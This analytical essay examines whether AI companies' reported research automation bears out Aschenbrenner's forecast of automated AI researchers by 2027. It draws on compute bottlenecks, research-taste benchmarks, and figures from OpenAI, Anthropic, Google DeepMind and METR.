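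The share *s* is a share of time, not of the number of tasks. An AI that could do 54 of 60 tasks would automate 90% of them, but if the other six took up half of everyone's time, the work would go at most twice as fast.

Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning in *Situational Awareness*. He writes that automating 70% of a job soon leaves the other 30% as the bottleneck, and that the last 10% of an AI researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate. He therefore gives a slower timetable alongside his main one. In the slower one, automated engineers with blind spots speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. Systems that can automate more than 90% of research speed up progress at least threefold in 2027 or 2028, and the tenfold speed-up comes in 2028 or 2029.

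The threefold figure is modest, because with 90% of the work automated, the automated part would need to go only about four times as fast to reach it. But on this timetable full automation could easily come after the end of 2027, and the systems that exist by then would fall short of his own definition of AGI. He expects that gap to last at most a few years, mainly because AI has been improving so quickly.

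The arithmetic also shows that a company could speed up its research a great deal using systems that can't replace anyone. Making 60% of each person's work six times as fast would double the overall pace of work. That alone wouldn't satisfy Anthropic, which wants to see progress itself double.

One weakness of the formula is that it assumes projects would still be run the same way. If coding and analysis took almost no time, the team might try twenty filters instead of debating which one to try, and so spend less time deciding. The human share of the work would then slow the project less than the formula implies. But someone would have to interpret twenty results, and the team would need enough chips to run twenty experiments.

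### Waiting for experiments

Even if AI did all sixty days of human work instantly, the forty days of training would remain, and the project would go 2.5 times as fast. Adding more automated researchers wouldn't shorten the training, because they would share the same chips.

Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck, and grants that a million times as much research effort won't bring progress a million times as fast. He still finds it hard to believe that automated researchers couldn't use the chips at least ten times as effectively. A thousand of them could each spend the equivalent of a month checking an experiment before it started. Colleagues he asked at AI companies agreed that most projects could cut their computation by a factor of three to ten by avoiding silly bugs, getting things right the first time and running only the most informative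 experiments. Companies will also be able to run more experiments as they buy more chips and algorithms improve. After effective compute grows by five more orders of magnitude, the cluster that trains one leading model could instead run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year.

The best counterargument he has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside AI companies make most of the algorithmic progress in the leading models. Bradbury thinks this is because the academics don't have enough computing power. If Bradbury is right, a huge number of automated researchers with no extra chips might contribute as little as the academics do.

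Situational Awareness answers that academics mostly worked on the wrong things and couldn't see what the companies already knew. There is probably a lot of truth in this. But if thousands of capable people contributed little because they chose the wrong problems, then choosing problems must be an important and difficult part of the job. Aschenbrenner also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI, although it didn't seem to be pulling far ahead. That suggests computing power isn't enough on its own, though researchers may still need it.

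Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own software, but finds the objection unconvincing. OpenAI expects that computing power may hold back progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

### Measuring judgement with computation

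A researcher with good judgement learns more from each experiment, so one way to measure judgement is by how much computation it saves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this idea to compare models with human experts on eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

Jaffe and Sherburn separated judgement from programming by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test proposed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but wrote no code. A second agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments and reported the results. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours, within a total of 120 hours. For comparison, they recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task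 with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

If an expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best expert attempts, but how much better is unclear. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

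These results support the part of Aschenbrenner's case that most needed evidence. He guessed that automated researchers could use computation ten times as effectively as people. Going from 2.3 to 10 takes a little over two doublings, or about six months at the recent pace. In the filtering project, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the forty days of waiting to about 17. The project would go nearly six times as fast if AI also did everything else instantly, but less than four times as fast if people kept the ten days of choosing and judging.

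Going from one chip to a company's clusters is a big step, though. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to score, usually in under ten minutes, and real research rarely has such a clear measure of progress. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so that a model had to work out what counted as better, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so their performance might have dropped as much.

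The multiplier also measures how quickly a model catches up with the expert, not how far it goes afterwards. The quality of models' final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right, because late improvements tend to be small and even a slightly better result may take much more computation. The multiplier is useful for judging how soon models will reach a known standard, but the slower trend is probably the better guide to whether they will make discoveries that people wouldn't.

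Jaffe and Sherburn looked for signs of such discoveries in 540 of the models' chosen solutions. Most either tuned a known method or combined several, some changed a part of one, and none contained a structural part that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either. By the same classification, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not reward it. The models' progress could still slow down once known ideas run out.

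A clearer weakness in the transcripts is that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Without this check, a researcher on the filtering project might mistake a 5% improvement that was due to chance for a real one.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models for the kind of intuition that the senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's anecdote had. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier ones, and asked them to predict the scores. Models have closed about half of the gap between the crudest guess, that each experiment will score the same as the last, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it around October 2030, which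 is later than Aschenbrenner seems to expect. But he had in mind models trained specifically to predict results, which these weren't, and the test doesn't show how well a senior researcher would do.

### Choosing the problem

TasteVal gives everyone a fixed problem, so it doesn't test the *decide* phase. *TastyBench* similarly distinguishes choosing good projects from "tactical" taste, which covers designing and interpreting experiments. A model could become far better than people at the tactical part and still use a company's chips on questions that don't matter.

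*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and comparing their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with them on 77%. Most models did little better than chance, and the margin of error for each is about ten percentage points.

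The bigger difficulty is knowing which answers are right. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by having them talk through their disagreements, then keeping only confident judgements and pairs with clearly different scores. Nobody had carried out the projects to see which turned out better, so the study compared the models with expert opinion. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them.

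People would still choose the research problems for OpenAI's supervised researcher, so OpenAI could build it without automating that choice. Aschenbrenner's automated researcher would have to choose its own problems, and so would any system that replaced Anthropic's whole research staff.

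## How far AI companies have automated their own research

Since September 2026, figures have come out on how much of the research AI now does at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test Aschenbrenner's inference only if models have made a second jump about the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If effective compute had grown by only two of the five orders of magnitude he expected, the absence of automated researchers would not be evidence against his inference.

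### How much of the second jump has happened

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. In 2025 it estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, 25 times as many, or 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. AI companies have almost certainly trained larger models since, but they rarely publish the details. Epoch AI found that training computation grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. If that trend continued, training computation has grown by 2.2 to 2.6 OOMs in the 3.7 years since GPT-4's release.

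Gains from better algorithms are harder to estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that the computation needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better algorithms add 1.7 orders of magnitude over 3.7 years.

| OOMs since GPT-4 | Low | Middle | High |
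|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Algorithms | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

The low column assumes that nobody has used more computation than xAI did for Grok 4, which is hard to believe. The high column uses the fast end of both trends. On the middle estimate, effective compute has grown about 8,000-fold, or 3.9 orders of magnitude, and must grow about 13-fold more to complete the jump. If Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude arrived evenly between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027, 3.9 would be due by now. The inputs may therefore be exactly on his schedule, although the range is so wide that the close match is partly luck.

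These trends also leave out any recent acceleration. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic doubled in speed over the past year. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in premise 3, an extra year's progress is worth about one more OOM, and Anthropic's best models may have made nearly all of the second jump. Models had already completed it in February as measured by METR's time horizon. The inference has therefore had a fair test, though that test may not be over.

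### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, and Fortune (2026) noted that it had done so by its own metrics. The most quoted of these is the ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays in OpenAI's research organisation, which had reached 3.1 by mid-August. OpenAI counted every eight hours of agent running time as one workday. Before June, the ratio was below 1.

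*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. An agent that spends all night retrying a failed installation adds as much to the total as one that spends the same time finding a serious bug. But the figure could also understate what agents contribute, because an agent can often finish in minutes what takes a person hours.

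OpenAI's spending is better evidence that researchers find the agents useful. The median user among its researchers used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, which comes to $150,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day, and that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. OpenAI pays less than that to run its own models and has obvious reasons to encourage their use, so these sums don't show what the work is worth.

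OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power grew a lot over the same period. More chips would allow more experiments even if the agents contributed nothing.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by the six phases in Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share in January. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

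That fraction is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. Abandoning a project takes one sentence, while writing the code for one takes perhaps a million tokens, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents made every decision. The clearer evidence is OpenAI's own statement that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

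OpenAI measured how often agents succeed by having an AI system review researchers' sessions, judge the outcome of each task and estimate how long a person would have needed. Success rates mostly rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once. This figure doesn't distinguish between correcting a file name and telling the agent that its whole approach was wrong. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the research tasks that need the most judgement.

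OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months. The true improvement could be larger, since people presumably give agents harder work as the agents get better, or smaller, if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

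The rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI automated whatever a computer can check, because code is easier to test than a training run is to check for subtle problems. The coding tasks may have been longer, though, which would lower their rate.

OpenAI's AI intern is supposed to handle some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, yet in October the company's agents completed without help only about a third of tasks lasting most of a day. That result is consistent with the goal only because the definition of the intern says "under human direction", which allows any number of interventions. An employer would expect a human intern to need such help, but not someone hired to take over a researcher's job.

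Agents appear to have replaced people in one small area of research support. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run. Fewer people came this year, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by humans, so agents probably answer them now. This frees time for the people who gave the help and spares those who needed it the wait.

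OpenAI's next goal, a supervised AI researcher by March 2028, falls about three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline and asks for less than he predicted.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

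METR suggested in a July 2026 note that the overstatement could be large. AI might use more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. It might also speed people up twentyfold on code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. If half of the eightfold output is padding, and half of the rest is code worth a tenth of the usual amount, the engineer is producing about 2.2 times as much value as in 2024.

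Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the claim that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, guesses, with low confidence, that AI had sped up the staff's work by about 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering. It thinks well-informed employees who had considered the question in detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

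METR has run trials in which software developers do some tasks with AI and some without, and found that the developers' own estimates of the speed-up were quite unreliable. In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for returning developers and 4% for newly recruited ones. Both confidence intervals included no saving at all. But METR believed the true gains could be much larger, because the experiment tended to lose the developers and tasks that AI helped most. These trials used the AI of late 2025 and open-source projects, so they are better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about productivity at Anthropic today.

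Anthropic has also relied on surveys of its staff. In May, METR criticised how Anthropic's February risk report used one, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

METR tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning problem. According to third-party notes on the model's release (*METR*), Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. An experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of those ideas, implement them and test them. The model could do a respectable week's work on a problem someone else had chosen, but it was poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. In September,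 Anthropic said a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, was still well below its human researchers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR also looked directly for signs that research at Anthropic was speeding up. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of the companies' models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

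METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published part of its evidence relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

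Calling progress "twice as fast" assumes that equal distances on the index are equal amounts of progress. Even then, the result depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

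In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump at the start of the Mythos family, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the scores quite well. Mythos models are larger than the Opus models before them, so the jump could come from their size and not from AI's help with research. METR and dprkay agree that a jump alone can't explain the data, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration might.

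METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7.

Outsiders can't check that guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR also disclosed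 that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

Despite the acceleration, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic told METR about early "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to progress speeding up further over the next year.

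### A threshold at exactly two

These findings also bear on Anthropic's promise to treat a doubling in the pace of progress as a reason for stronger safeguards. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had "not yet" doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

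METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the time Anthropic filed to go public, it was saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reads the company's policy and METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. The policy requires only that automation be a *plausible* cause of the doubling.

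Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes that judgement and objects to people treating the news as a surprise. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Anthropic had estimated the acceleration in its documents at 1.5 times or more with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 times with a later Haiku model. Including unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 times. Anyone who looked only at public models could still have argued that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed.

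No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's public answer of "not yet" was defensible as a central estimate, but it was firmer than the company's private answer.

### What a doubling implies for the researchers

Faster progress overall requires an even larger speed-up of the people doing the research. Cotra explains why. Counted in OOMs, the growth of effective compute is the sum of the growth in training computation and in algorithmic efficiency. Let *w* be the share of the normal growth that comes from training computation. If that part doesn't speed up, then to double the total, algorithmic progress has to go

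(2 − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

times as fast. That is 3 times if the two parts are equal, and 2.5 times if computation contributes a third.

Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments. Cotra uses the simplest model, in which the pace of progress is proportional to √(labour × computation). Without extra chips, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, she gets a range of 4 to 9 times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to perhaps 10, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff say informally that they get about a twelvefold gain from internal models. Cotra notes that this agrees with her estimate, but METR has found this kind of self-report unreliable.

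In its July note, METR guessed that speeding up researchers about 3.5 times would double the overall output of research and development. By the same square-root rule, that speed-up would nearly double research output alone, since √3.5 is about 1.9. The gap between 3.5 and 10 therefore comes largely from what has to double and how quickly ideas are assumed to get harder to find.

If the true speedup is tenfold, Amdahl's law implies that AI has taken over at least 90% of the work that used to take up researchers' time. If it is fourfold, the minimum is 75%. Either share would be surprisingly high at a company that rates one of its recent models well below its human researchers, which is a reason to suspect that the acceleration, or AI's part in it, is smaller than METR's central estimate. Alternatively, the work people still do may take little of their time but be very hard to automate.

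### Google DeepMind's steady line

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

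People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which is compatible with AI writing most of the code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that the share of Google's new code that AI generates and developers then review rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%. A developer can explain a change to an agent and correct the result without typing any of the code, but this still takes time. If it takes most of the time the change used to take, the work hardly goes faster.

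In an interview reported on 29 November in The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*), Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This appears to contradict the October report, but METR warned in a July note that people use the term in very different senses. Some apply it whenever a model's abilities help to make better models, while others reserve it for cases where this feedback is strong. In the first sense, every company whose agents write its training code is already doing it, even if its pace of progress hasn't changed.

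On that reading, the remark and the October report can both be true. If Kavukcuoglu instead meant feedback strong enough to speed up progress, either a lot changed in a few weeks or one of the two accounts is wrong. The October figures deserve more weight because they are based on measurements, and Kavukcuoglu gave none.

The contrast with Anthropic is harder to explain. Anthropic's models may be better at research, or its staff may rely on them more. But when METR included every developer's models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, as one would expect if some companies had sped up and others hadn't, or if Anthropic's starting point had been unusually low. Each company also uses its own index, so a steady line at one and a steepening line at another may not be directly comparable.

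### On course, or short of a researcher

Defenders of Aschenbrenner can say that his forecast is largely on course, because the inputs are close to his schedule and he has a little over a year left. A doubling of progress at Anthropic in 2026 also matches the slower of his two timetables. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year.

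Google is a problem for this reading. If another large part of a jump brings automated research close, Google's progress should speed up too, since it has some of the best models and enormous computing power. OpenAI's dates also fit the reading poorly. The company knows its unreleased models better than any outsider does, yet it hopes for only a *supervised* researcher in 2028. The slower timetable only partly helps someone defending the original claim, because full automation could easily come after the original deadline.

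Critics say that AI has become much more capable without replacing researchers as promised. People at OpenAI still choose the problems, and people at Google still have a hand in most code changes. Nothing that METR could publish describes a model at Anthropic doing a researcher's whole job. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that leading agents still perform poorly on open-ended research and that this is an unresolved bottleneck, though further progress may not depend on resolving it. It also warns that some bottlenecks go unnoticed until they slow progress. For example, few people foresaw how much good practice environments for models would matter before companies needed them.

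Critics don't explain the speed of change well. Agents at OpenAI more than doubled their unaided success on the longer tasks in seven months, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's continuing acceleration to AI. If agents were only producing code that nobody needed, progress shouldn't have accelerated. Critics can argue that METR's estimate is too high, and its own range goes down to 1.3, but most of the evidence that would settle this is secret. They can also argue that the last few tasks are different in kind. That may be true, but neither company has published a measurement of how well AI chooses research problems, so the claim is untested. So is the defenders' expectation that AI will gain this ability along with the others.

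The 2027 date may also become a poor test, because the companies might slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. OpenAI has already restricted work on one class of models for security reasons. In the first week of its August restrictions, it cut the chips allotted to those models by 59%, but it offset about 85% of that cut by giving other models more chips, so the total computation in use hardly fell. A broader slowdown could delay automated researchers past 2027 even if the second jump would have been enough to produce them.
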